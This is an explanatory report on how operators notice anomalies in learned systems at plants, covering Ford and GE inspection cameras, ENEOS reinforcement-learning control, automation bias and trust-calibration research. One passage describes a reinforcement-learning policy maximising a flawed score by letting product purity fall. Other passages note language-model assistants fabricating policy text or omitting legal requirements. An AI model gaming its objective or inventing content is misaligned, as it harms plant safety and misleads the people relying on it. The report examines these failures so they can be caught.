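# How operators of learned systems in plants and factories notice and report anomalies

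## What learned systems do in a plant and how they go wrong

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Plants and factories use learned systems to inspect parts, predict breakdowns, recommend process settings, move valves directly and draft text. Most work alongside an operator, a worker who runs or supervises a process, machine or inspection station. In a study, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, identified more than 250 uses that could affect health and safety, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. These were in maintenance, safety management, control of equipment and process plant, and monitoring of workers. The count includes potential uses as well as those already in service, so it is a better measure of the breadth of interest than of the extent of adoption.

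Learned systems can be wrong without raising an alarm, and the operator is often the first person who could notice. An anomaly is behaviour of a learned system that a competent operator finds wrong or cannot explain, whether or not harm follows.

### The main uses and what the operator sees

In visual inspection, a camera photographs a part and a model classifies the picture as pass or fail. WardsAuto (2026) described the system that Ford runs with IBM's software at 17 North American plants. Ford trains the models on pictures of good and bad assemblies. On the line, a workstation with an iPhone identifies the vehicle and its build. The phone then photographs a part, such as an electrical connector, and the model on the phone returns a result immediately. If the connector fails, the system logs the concern, the operator reseats the connector, and a process coach at the station clears the vehicle.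 Ford counts 150 million inspections and 400,000 flagged problems that a worker might have missed, or about one flag in 375 inspections. These counts don't measure how often the system passed a defect.

At a GE Appliances plant in Georgia, the signal is harder to ignore. When a camera detects the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music, according to Michigan Public's *'It can outthink me'* (2026). In both factories, the system alerts the operator only to parts it rejects, so a bad part that the model passes continues down the line unflagged.

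Predictive maintenance applies similar methods to vibration, temperature and repair records. The model estimates whether a machine will fail within some period, and a maintenance planner sees a warning or a ranked list of machines. In a fictional case in guidance from the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the goal is 30 days' notice of a generator failure. It is hard to tell whether such warnings are right, because replacing a worn bearing in time prevents the breakdown that would have confirmed the warning. Someone has to examine the old bearing to find out whether it was sound.

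An advisory system recommends a change to the equipment's settings, which a person then makes or rejects. In closed-loop control, the system makes the change itself. One distillation column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan has gone through both stages. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Its operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers could not balance a steady liquid level against the recovery of waste heat.

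ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the steps that ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura presented in 2026. The team trained the model on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers checked the model's behaviour. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. After that, the model moved the valves itself. Its first long run lasted 35 days in early 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022), and ENEOS formally adopted the model in March 2023 after almost a year of field testing (Yokogawa, 2023). Sakura said the model had run for more than four years without model-related problems and had used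 about 40% less steam than manual control in its first year.

All of this comes from the vendor, its customer or coverage that the vendor paid for, though not all of it is flattering. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the ENEOS production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. The model was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Those calls were anomaly reports by the definition above, but the run ended with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification, so the strange moves were apparently sound. An operator at the panel has no quick way to tell a move that is better than a human's from a mistake.

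Finally, language-model assistants produce text on request. In *Making Safety Communication Understandable* (2026), Christina Brundage, a safety specialist at a Cargill ground beef plant in South Carolina with 350 employees, describes how AI supports safety communication there. Many workers use such tools without waiting for their employer to supply them. The software firm Punchcard Systems and the pollster Angus Reid surveyed 1,100 Canadian workers and found that 49% of those in heavy industry use AI (BetaKit, *Half of heavy industrial workers use AI, but workplace training is lacking*). Of those users, 70% had received no formal training. They mostly trusted the tools with paperwork, technical documents and how-to questions, but not with decisions that affect safety. However, a how-to answer about a machine can easily affect safety too.

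### How they fail

A model is dependable, at best, under conditions like those in its training data. Its operating range is the set of conditions in which it has been trained and tested and the plant is allowed to use it. Outside that range, the model still returns an answer. For example, a classifier that can only output pass or fail will label a photograph of a glove as one or the other.

This kind of error is hard to see in overall accuracy figures. Suppose a supplier changes the colour of a connector on one car in 100, one connector in 50 is badly seated, and the model passes every connector in the new colour. The system then misses every badly seated connector in that colour, but this adds only one error per 5,000 cars, which nobody will notice in a monthly average.

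Evidence of this weakness in real factories is patchy. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) reviews research on systems that monitor workers for fatigue and strain. In a study of 43 workers in a working factory, models trained on one demographic group were much less accurate on others. The survey also found that developers test camera-based posture assessment mostly under controlled conditions, with few systematic trials involving blocked views, changing light and people who move unpredictably. These systems monitor workers rather than parts, so the finding applies to product inspection only by analogy, though lighting and blocked views cause problems for any camera.

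Drift is loss of accuracy over time because the process, materials or sensors no longer match the training data. Heat exchangers foul, catalysts age, oil mist settles on a lens, or the plant starts buying a cheaper resin. Usually no single event marks the start, and each day's output looks much like the previous day's. A change causes drift only if the training did not cover it. In its first year, the ENEOS model worked through seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed, according to Control Global. After a maintenance shutdown in spring 2022, the team revised the model using data from its operation, and has kept refining it since.

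A faulty sensor can cause errors in the output of a well-trained model. A dead sensor is usually easy to spot because it reads zero or far off the scale, but a sensor that reads two degrees low is hard to notice. The model combines the wrong reading with dozens of correct ones, so the error is diluted in the output and hard to trace back to the sensor.

The objective may also be wrong. Reinforcement learning needs a score to maximise, and for a distillation column one might write:

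score = − a × (level − target)² − b × (steam used) − c × (impurity above the limit)

Engineers choose the weights a, b and c. (The formula is an illustration, not the one in use at Yokkaichi.) If c is too small, or if the training data contain too few measurements of impurity, the policy with the highest score saves steam by letting purity fall. The software is doing what the formula rewards, not malfunctioning, so it will get full marks on a test that uses the same formula. Engineers at ENEOS and Yokogawa provided a partial safeguard by reviewing the model and sending it back for more training when its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Predictive maintenance has a similar problem, since a model penalised heavily for missed failures will tend to issue many false warnings.

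Language models add invented text. *Revolutionizing safety through AI-assisted documents*, a safety consultant's account in The Safety Mag, describes a project for a plastics manufacturer in which an assistant drafted safety policies from published standards. The assistant cut writing time by about two-thirds. The drafts were generally good, but some contained fabricated information and passages carried over from unrelated policies. Someone who knew the standards could find those errors by reading the drafts.

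Omissions are harder to find because there is no sentence to check. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a small drug maker in Michigan (FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026)). The firm had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master production records. It had also distributed drugs without process validation, the legally required demonstration that a manufacturing process reliably yields the intended product. When inspectors raised this, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never told it. The firm had taken the missing information as evidence that there was no requirement. The software was not the only problem, since inspectors also found insects in the building and untested batches.

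### The Ford case of June 2026

In June 2026 news outlets around the world reported that Ford had rehired hundreds of experienced people because its AI had failed at quality control. The quotes from Ford's executives support part of that story.

The story came from a press call that Bloomberg covered, in an article reprinted by the trade paper TTNews as *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that Ford had mistakenly thought introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said that the company had been relying more and more on automated quality systems. Over three years Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees and others from suppliers, to train younger staff, run mandatory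 meetings on quality problems and reprogram AI tools. The headline uses the word "inspectors", but the article and the company's press release, Ford (2026), both describe engineers. The release gives their number as roughly 300, places their work in design reviews before blueprints reach the factory, and does not mention AI falling short.

The *Earnings call transcript* (2025) shows that, eight months before the rehiring announcement, Galhotra told investors Ford had added 900 AI-powered cameras across its plants, and he presented them as progress. IBTimes UK's *Ford Forces Major AI Pivot, Re-Hiring 300 Veteran Human Engineers* connected the two announcements. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* reported that the 900 cameras had missed defects that experienced engineers caught, but no executive makes that claim in this coverage. Ford still uses the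 cameras. It told Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, that its vision system now runs at 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras.

Ford admitted that it trained its tools on the written requirements, and that the tools lacked what veteran engineers had learned over many product cycles and had presumably never written down. That failure is believable and important, but it doesn't show how often an inspection camera passes a bad connector. Ford rose from 10th to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2026 survey of new cars, but it is unclear whether the veteran engineers made the difference. Over the same few years, Ford also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing and overhauled its software testing, and its largest gain in the survey was in infotainment.

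### Why these faults are hard to see

When a pump fails, the flow drops, the pressure falls below a limit and an alarm sounds. The pump stays broken until someone repairs it, so a fitter who arrives an hour later finds the same fault the operator reported. Conventional alarms fail too, but each follows a rule short enough to write on one line. To test an alarm that should sound above 72°C, a technician can simulate 73°C and check that it sounds.

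A learned system that has gone wrong usually gives operators none of these signs. Its output stays within limits and looks plausible, whether it is a reflux setting that operators have seen many times, a green tick or a well-written paragraph. The fault also comes and goes, because it depends on a particular combination of inputs that may have passed by the time an engineer looks.

Conventional safety layers only partly make up for this. At Yokkaichi the model works within rule-based limits, the older alarms and interlocks (automatic trips that shut equipment down) remain active, and operators can switch the model off. Control Global quotes Sakura's principle that the model "was never the only safety barrier". These layers keep a column from becoming dangerous, but they do not respond to a setting that is wrong for the current feed if it is within every limit and triggers no alarm. Only a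 person, a laboratory result or a separate check on the model will catch that mistake.

### An invented example: the distillation column

In a fictional plant, a distillation column separates two liquids by their boiling points. Vapour rises to the top and condenses. Part of the liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, flows back down the column. More reflux makes the product purer but uses more steam. An advisory system reads 40 sensors and every 15 minutes recommends a reflux ratio, which is the number of litres to send back for each litre drawn off. The operator accepts or rejects each recommendation.

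During a maintenance shutdown, a technician refits a temperature sensor near the top of the column. From then on it reads 1.5°C low, showing 66.5°C when the true temperature is the usual 68.0°C. A cooler top normally means the product contains less of the heavier liquid, so the readings match those of a column that is making its product purer than necessary. The model therefore recommends slightly less reflux, to save steam. Over four days its recommendation falls from 3.0 to 2.8. The operators have seen values from 2.6 to 3.4 that year, so they accept the change.

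As the reflux falls, more of the heavier liquid reaches the top and the true temperature rises to 69.5°C. The display now shows 68.0°C, as everyone expects, and the high-temperature alarm, set at 72°C, does not go off. For a few hours the feed comes from a different tank, the model's output depends mainly on other sensors, and its advice is correct again. The laboratory tests one sample a day against a minimum purity of 99.5%, and the results over four days are 99.7, 99.6, 99.5 and 99.4%. Each drop is no larger than the normal variation between samples, but by the fourth day the product is out of specification.

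A conventional controller on the same sensor would have made the same error, but a technician would have had one input to suspect instead of 40. An operator who looked could have found signs of the error. Steam use was lower than before the shutdown at the same feed rate, and a second thermometer two trays down no longer agreed with the first. Nothing on the screen prompted anyone to make these comparisons. Reliance means acting on a system's output, or on its silence, without independent checking. Each time an operator accepted the recommendation without such a check, that was reliance, and because the advice was wrong, it was also over-reliance.

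## How far operators rely on automated advice

The operators in the column example accepted wrong advice for four days because nothing about it looked odd. Psychologists were studying this behaviour long before plants had learned systems, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, and they have two names for it. Complacency means people stop monitoring a process closely because an automatic system is monitoring it. Automation bias means they treat the system's advice as a substitute for looking at the other evidence. Either can lead to an error of omission, in which the system gives no warning and the person does nothing. Automation bias can also lead to an error of commission, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation. The column operators made an error of commission when they cut the reflux on the system's advice, and an error of omission when they failed to compare the two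 thermometers.

### Complacency

In the classic experiment, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a PC-based flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. For some participants, the share it detected was constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

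After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. In a further test, the participants' only task was monitoring, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability was constant. People were therefore able to monitor the machine, but they did it badly when they had other work to do and its reliability stayed constant.

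Panel operators usually have other work to do, such as answering the phone, issuing permits and looking after several units at once. A trial in which someone watches only the new system will therefore overstate how many of its errors operators will catch in normal use.

Skipping checks can also be a sensible use of time. The reflux adviser in the invented example makes 32 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and that a proper check takes two minutes. An operator who checked every recommendation would find an error about once every 31 shifts, after about 33 hours of checking. Few operators would keep that up or get the time for it from their supervisors.

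### When the system chooses the action

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms to illustrate degrees of automation. A master alarm signals only that something is wrong. An alarm that also names the problem is more automated, and one that recommends a response as well is more automated still.

In 2014 researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A value of +1 would mean that performance improved with every step up in automation. More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked, with an average correlation of +0.51. More automation tended to worsen performance when the automation failed and people had to take over, with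 a correlation of −0.34.

The pattern was sharpest in the six experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also select an action. The correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, but the second figure rests on very little data because some of the six did not measure failure. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay better informed about the process. If that is right, an advisory system that recommends a reflux ratio carries more risk than an equally accurate predictive maintenance model that only estimates the chance of a breakdown.

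Applying these results to learned systems requires care. In the failure trials, the automation stopped completely and the participants had to do its job by hand, so they knew that it had failed. A learned system that gives plausible but wrong advice does not force anyone to take over. The closest measure in the pooled data is situation awareness, or knowing what the process is doing and what it is likely to do next. The researchers counted following incorrect advice as a loss of situation awareness. Its correlation with the degree of automation was −0.29, but awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

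The participants were also mostly students. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts, in realistic simulations of flying, air traffic control and drone control. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study complex settings directly and draw design principles from them. This objection has some force for a chemical plant, where a crew shares the work and a shift lasts far longer than a laboratory session, but it doesn't show that plant operators are less prone to complacency.

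### The simulated formaldehyde plant

The European research project Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems studied this question in a setting closer to the process industry. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. One group's screen showed an alarm list, a production graph and written procedures. The other group's screen also had a box with AI suggestions.

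Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant switches to a backup that starts slowly, and turns down a pump to slow the fall in pressure.
- A temperature control fails in the heat recovery section, which sets off a flood of alarms. Nobody can repair the fault from the control room, so the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator deals with it.

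The suggestions came from two models. The first was an influence diagram, a network of probabilities and values that the team built from expert knowledge and the physics of the equipment. It estimated which fault was most likely and selected the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over possible faults of (probability of the fault × value of the action if that fault is present)

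The participant then saw the probable cause, sometimes before any alarm had sounded, and a shortened procedure. If a step required an exact setting, a model trained by reinforcement learning to keep the process near its target values calculated it. The screen showed that setting only if it fell within a reasonable range supplied by the influence diagram, and otherwise showed the range. This is a sensible guard against extreme settings, but it doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis comes from the same influence diagram as the range.

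The group with AI reacted faster, recovered the plant faster, triggered fewer alarms, opened fewer detailed displays and rated its workload as lower. However, the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and the consequences of the faults were about equally severe. Abbas and colleagues compared the groups' averages without testing whether the differences were statistically significant.

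They report the other results inconsistently. They write in the abstract and conclusion that situation awareness rose with AI support, but in the results and discussion that it fell. The results section is the better guide, since it describes the questionnaire scores directly, and a fall would also match the average in the pooled experiments. The confusion may come from a separate finding that, within the AI group, people who followed the suggestions more closely had higher awareness scores. Questionnaire scores are also an imperfect measure of awareness, since a participant who has missed a drifting sensor can still feel well informed.

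Abbas and colleagues also contradict themselves about which group performed better overall. They name the group without AI in the results and the group with AI in the discussion. They graded overall performance by recovery time, and the AI group recovered faster, so the discussion is probably right. The group sizes, 23 and 25, also do not add up to 47.

### What the participants looked at

Eye trackers showed that during critical alarms, the group with AI looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the written procedure. Some people followed only the suggestions, some compared them with the procedure, and at least one used only the procedure.

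Abbas and colleagues chose six participants with different habits and compared them in pairs. A participant who checked the AI's suggestions against the procedure took longer to recover, had more alarms and suffered worse consequences than one who simply followed the suggestions and recommended settings. A participant who used only the procedure was also slower than the AI user in the same pair. Six hand-picked people can't establish a general rule, but the results are in the direction one would expect, since checking advice that is always right only takes extra time.

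The team assumed the recommended settings were always optimal and recorded any departure from them as an error. Under this scoring, the fastest and most obedient participant looks like the best operator, and nobody can earn credit for rejecting a bad suggestion. The experiment therefore does not show how operators respond to wrong advice, which is the situation that matters most for noticing anomalies.

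The same assumption shaped the team's next step, a model trained to predict from the control room's logs when a participant was about to fail. It was 95.8% accurate in the alarm flood. The team proposes using it to warn the operator or to ask for permission to automate the recovery. The framework checks the operator's condition but not whether the diagnosis behind the advice is correct.

The participants were students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. Novices probably have less reason than experienced operators to doubt a suggestion, and less knowledge to judge it by. Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a decision aid for abnormal conditions in nuclear plants, in which errors and decision time both fell by 25%. Its 32 participants were also graduate students.

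### The 2025 analyses

Two later papers from the project add statistical tests. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of sessions on the same simulator, with 92 participants in four groups of 23, and analysed 87 after exclusions. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process. The first group had no system for sorting alarms by importance. The second had one, with procedures on paper. The third had sorted alarms and procedures on the screen, and the fourth had AI suggestions as well.

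Comparing the third and fourth groups shows the effect of the AI. In the two easier scenarios, people with AI reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and scored better on overall performance. The share of people who failed outright did not differ significantly in either of these scenarios. In the alarm flood, the only clear difference was that people with AI acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018). Amazu and colleagues ran 34 tests comparing these two groups, so one p-value that low could easily occur by chance.

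They also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's probability of success. For the alarm flood, the models disagree about whether the AI helped:

| Support in the alarm flood | Success, Bayesian network | Success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Sorted alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Sorted alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
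| Sorted alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 31% | 45% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the models handle the groups. The regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so its estimates can only rise or fall steadily from the first group to the fourth. The Bayesian network can represent a rise followed by a fall, so it is likely to be closer to what happened. Even in the network's estimates, the difference between 36% and 31% is about one person in a group of 21. The data do not show that the AI made the alarm flood worse, but they give no good evidence that it helped. Amazu and colleagues warn against relying too much on such systems in difficult situations.

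The suggestions saved the most time on faults that nearly everyone could handle, which weakens the case for installing an adviser mainly for emergencies. In the easiest scenario, the Bayesian network estimated a 98% or 99% probability of success for every group.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, compared physiological measurements from 41 participants, 21 of whom had AI support. Pupils widen under mental effort, and the AI group's pupils were significantly smaller during critical alarms (p = 0.003). Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Mietkiewicz and colleagues interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental load, but Abbas and colleagues had allowed that people with AI support may have found the task less engaging. Pupil size alone can't distinguish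 these explanations. The difference matters for safety because a relaxed operator may have attention to spare for the rest of the plant, while a disengaged one may not notice that the advice has gone wrong.

None of these analyses tests how professional operators respond to wrong advice. An inspection experiment with Siemens factory workers comes closer, but it was designed to test whether explanations help. A direct test in a control room would be simple to design. The experimenters would give experienced operators mostly sound recommendations, insert a few plausible wrong ones without warning, and count how many of each kind the operators accepted.

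### Why most alarms can be false

Operators also learn from a system's mistakes, and false alarms are the mistakes they see most often. Suppose a learned system checks 10,000 items, 10 of which have a real fault. The system detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of sound items. On average, it would raise about 200 false alarms and detect 9 or 10 faults, even though both rates look good.

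The system will catch 9.5 faults on average. It will also raise false alarms on 2% of the 9,990 sound items, or about 200. Of roughly 209 alarms, only 9.5 are real, which is about one in 22. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of items with a fault (0.001), d is the detection rate (0.95) and f is the false alarm rate (0.02).

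Catching more faults would barely help, since even if the system caught all 10, only about one alarm in 21 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would help much more, because nearly one alarm in three would then be real. Most alarms are false mainly because faults are so rare. If 100 of the 10,000 items were faulty, the original system would also be right in about one alarm in three. A system can therefore perform well in a test that contains many defective parts and still annoy the people who work with it on a line that makes few of them.

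An inspector who handles 500 items a shift needs 20 shifts for the 10,000 checks. The inspector will see about ten alarms a shift, but a real one only every second shift. After a few weeks, an inspector who clears alarms with a quick glance does so because most alarms have been false, but will eventually give a real fault the same quick glance.

When the same system raises no alarm, it is almost always right. It passes about 9,791 items, which contain half a fault on average. That is one missed fault in about 19,600 passed items, or one every 40 shifts for this inspector. Hardly anyone would keep re-examining the items that the system passes.

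### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

In 2004, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished responding to an alarm from taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. A single question about "trust in the system" does not separate the two, because an inspector can ignore most alarms and still never look at a part the system has marked with a green tick.

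False alarms mainly weaken operators' response to alarms. They respond more slowly, check less carefully or silence the alarm without looking. When operators learn that the system has missed a fault, they mainly lose trust in its silence and start to check the process themselves. This takes time from their other tasks but makes the next miss easier to catch. Repeated false alarms may also make the system look so poor that operators stop trusting its silence.

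Operators discover a false alarm on the spot by examining the part, but they may learn of a missed defect only weeks later from a customer's complaint, or never. They therefore learn to doubt the system's alarms much faster than they learn to doubt that a part is sound when no alarm is raised.

In the formaldehyde simulator, sorting the alarms by importance had a clearer effect during the alarm flood than adding AI did. Among operators using paper procedures, those with sorted alarms failed less often than those without (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002). The alarms were genuine, so the result concerns overload rather than mistrust. It suggests that a plant should improve its alarms before buying an AI adviser to help operators cope with them.

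### When workers reject good advice

Under-reliance, or rejecting a system that is right, is easier to observe at work because overrides leave a record. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers at warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. The packers received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to fill it, but departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, often by choosing a larger box.

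The researchers found that packers departed from the algorithm's instructions for two reasons. Sometimes they had information that the algorithm lacked, and their solution was better. At other times the instructions were too hard or too tedious to follow exactly. The team then wrote a new version that predicted which packages would cause trouble and prescribed a larger box for them. In a randomised experiment, packers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of those packages, compared with 29.5% under the original version, and packing them took 4.5% less time. Some of the packers' apparent stubbornness was therefore evidence of a fault in the algorithm, which did not account for how people actually pack boxes.

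In a retail field experiment published in 2021, the economist Kohei Kawaguchi gave workers at a Japanese drinks company algorithmic advice on which products to stock in vending machines. The workers were reluctant to follow it, but more willing when the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account. Both experiments involved people doing their normal jobs, which makes them better evidence about workplaces than the student simulations. However, a badly chosen drink or an oversized box does little harm, while a process operator's wrong choice may damage equipment or hurt someone.

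The closest example from a process plant comes from ENEOS, whose operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were right to ask, although stopping it would apparently have been under-reliance.

Managers can't tell from the override rate alone whether operators rely on a system too much or too little. Suppose that a system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and that two operators each reject five. If one rejects five wrong recommendations and the other rejects five good ones, both have an override rate of 5%, but the first has accepted five wrong recommendations and the second has accepted all ten. To tell the two operators apart, someone has to check laboratory results, inspected parts or repair records to find out which recommendations were wrong. The rate will also fall if the plant penalises overrides, regardless of the quality of the advice.

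## How operators learn where a system is unreliable

To accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, an operator has to know when the system is likely to be wrong. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for matching trust to a system's actual reliability. Operators learn this poorly from daily work, more because of the numbers involved than because they are careless.

### Trust calibration

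Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, so an operator who trusts a controller may still be too busy to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

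Operators whose trust in a system is right on average can still trust it too much or too little at a critical moment. Lee and See therefore add two requirements. Resolution means that trust changes noticeably when the system's capability changes. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function or mode rather than to the whole system.

Suppose the reflux adviser on the distillation column is right 99% of the time on the usual feed, but only 60% of the time on an unusual feed that runs for 2% of the column's hours. Its average accuracy is about 98%. An operator who expects 98% accuracy regardless of the feed is correct on average, but four in ten of the recommendations they accept on the unusual feed will be wrong. About 45% of the adviser's errors occur on that feed.

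Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration presupposes a known right answer and a fixed standard. They accept the idea for well-defined problems, and much of an operator's work is well defined. For example, the laboratory can determine within a day whether the product meets 99.5% purity. But no laboratory test can determine how much extra steam a safer margin is worth, and the answer may change if the gas price rises.

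### Failures are rare

If a system fails in a share p of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is:

chance of no failure = (1 − p)^n

A system that fails once in 100 uses, on average, has a 37% chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure and a 5% chance of getting through 300. An operator who has seen no failures in 100 uses has therefore learned little about how reliable the system is, because that record is only about 2.5 times as likely with a system that fails once in 1,000 uses as with one that fails once in 100.

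The reflux adviser in the earlier calculation made 32 recommendations per shift and was wrong once in 1,000. About one operator in 20 would work 94 shifts, or several months, without receiving a wrong recommendation.

In practice, operators learn even less than the formula implies, because they can learn only from the failures they notice. If they notice one failure in five, the chance of noticing none in 300 uses at a 1% failure rate rises from 5% to 55%. Failures also come in runs. The badly fitted sensor on the column spoiled the advice for most of four days. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, that is more than 300 wrong recommendations, but they all had the same cause, so operators could learn only one lesson from them. If the system is unreliable on a feed that arrives six times a year, an operator on one of four crews will be on duty for only one or two of those deliveries.

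### Operators see only some of the outcomes

Suppose a maintenance planner replaces a bearing on every warning. After 100 replacements, the record shows 100 new bearings and no breakdowns, whether 90 of the old bearings were about to fail or only 10, so the planner can't tell how many warnings were false. The planner does learn about failures the system missed, because those machines stop. At an inspection station, by contrast, operators find out about false alarms but not misses.

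People also decide how much to look based on what they have already seen. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) examines how this affects idealised learners who apply probability theory without error. In one example, a learner takes two samples, then ten more if the results look good but only one more if they look bad. Most such learners end up underestimating what they are sampling, because further sampling corrects a lucky start much more than an unlucky one. Similarly, an operator who stops consulting the adviser after a bad first week gets no further results that could correct a low opinion of it.

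The bias reverses when people sample less after good results, and most then end up overrating what they sample. Operators do this when they check the advice less often as their confidence grows. The mathematics predicts the direction of the error in each case, but not its size in a plant.

### A supervisor who never finds out

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model of selective feedback. Their example is a doctor who decides, with a machine's advice, whether to perform a biopsy. The same model fits an inspector who decides whether to open a pump:

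1. Each pump has a fault with probability p.
2. The inspector and the machine each judge whether there is a fault. The machine is either better or worse at this than the inspector, who does not know which. The inspector's belief b is the probability that the machine is better.
3. The inspector combines both judgements, giving the machine's more weight when b is high, and opens the pump if the chance of a fault reaches a set level.
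4. An opened pump reveals the truth, and the inspector updates b by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the pump stays closed, b does not change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

The inspector follows the machine's recommendation when b is high enough and ignores it when b is low enough. For values in between, the inspector opens the pump either only if both judgements point to a fault or if at least one does, depending on the numbers.

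To follow the belief over time, de Véricourt and Gurkan convert it to L = ln(b / (1 − b)), which rises when b rises. Each opened pump adds a positive or negative amount to L. For an inspector who follows the machine, the average change per pump is:

average change in L = p × α × ln(αB / αW) + (1 − p) × (1 − β) × ln((1 − βB) / (1 − βW))

α is the share of faulty pumps that the machine flags, and β is the share of sound pumps that it passes. B and W mark the values for a better and a worse machine. The first term is positive, for real faults found, and the second is negative, for false alarms. The formula has no term for sound pumps that the machine correctly passed, because nobody opened them.

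An invented example shows how much this matters. One pump in ten has a fault. The inspector judges 85% of faulty pumps and 85% of sound ones correctly. A better machine would manage 95% of each and a worse one 70%. The machine is in fact the better one, and the inspector follows it for 1,000 pumps:

| What happens | Pumps | Effect on L, each | Total effect | Does the inspector find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
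| Machine flags a faulty pump | 95 | +0.31 | +29 | Yes |
| Machine flags a sound pump | 45 | −1.79 | −81 | Yes |
| Machine passes a sound pump | 855 | +0.31 | +261 | No |
| Machine passes a faulty pump | 5 | −1.79 | −9 | No |

All 1,000 results would add 200 to L and make the inspector almost certain that the machine is better. The inspector sees only 140 of them, which lower L by a net 52, so following a good machine weakens the inspector's belief in it.

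However, the belief continues to hover around 91%. If the inspector opens a pump whenever the chance of a fault is at least 20%, the belief has to exceed about 91% before the inspector follows the machine outright. Just below that point, the inspector opens a pump only when both judgements point to a fault. This screens out most of the machine's false alarms, so the belief climbs again. As a result, the inspector keeps overruling the machine even though it is better than the inspector at judging faults.

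De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that, in general, if the machine is better and faults are rarer than a certain threshold, the supervisor never becomes sure that it is better. If faults are more common, the supervisor eventually learns whether it is. In the pump example the threshold is 24%, and most plants would hope to have a smaller share of faulty pumps.

A worse machine has a higher threshold, a fault rate of 72% in the example. The supervisor learns that the machine is worse if the fault rate is below that threshold. Above it, the supervisor may settle on the truth or wrongly conclude that the machine is better, depending on early luck. When most pumps are faulty, even a poor machine's flags are mostly right, and a supervisor who follows it no longer sees the faults it misses. This could happen with a diagnostic tool that workers use only on equipment they already suspect is faulty.

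Supervisors who mistrust the machine enough to give their own judgement some extra weight still face both problems. Those who count each machine error too heavily can become permanently convinced that a better machine is worse.

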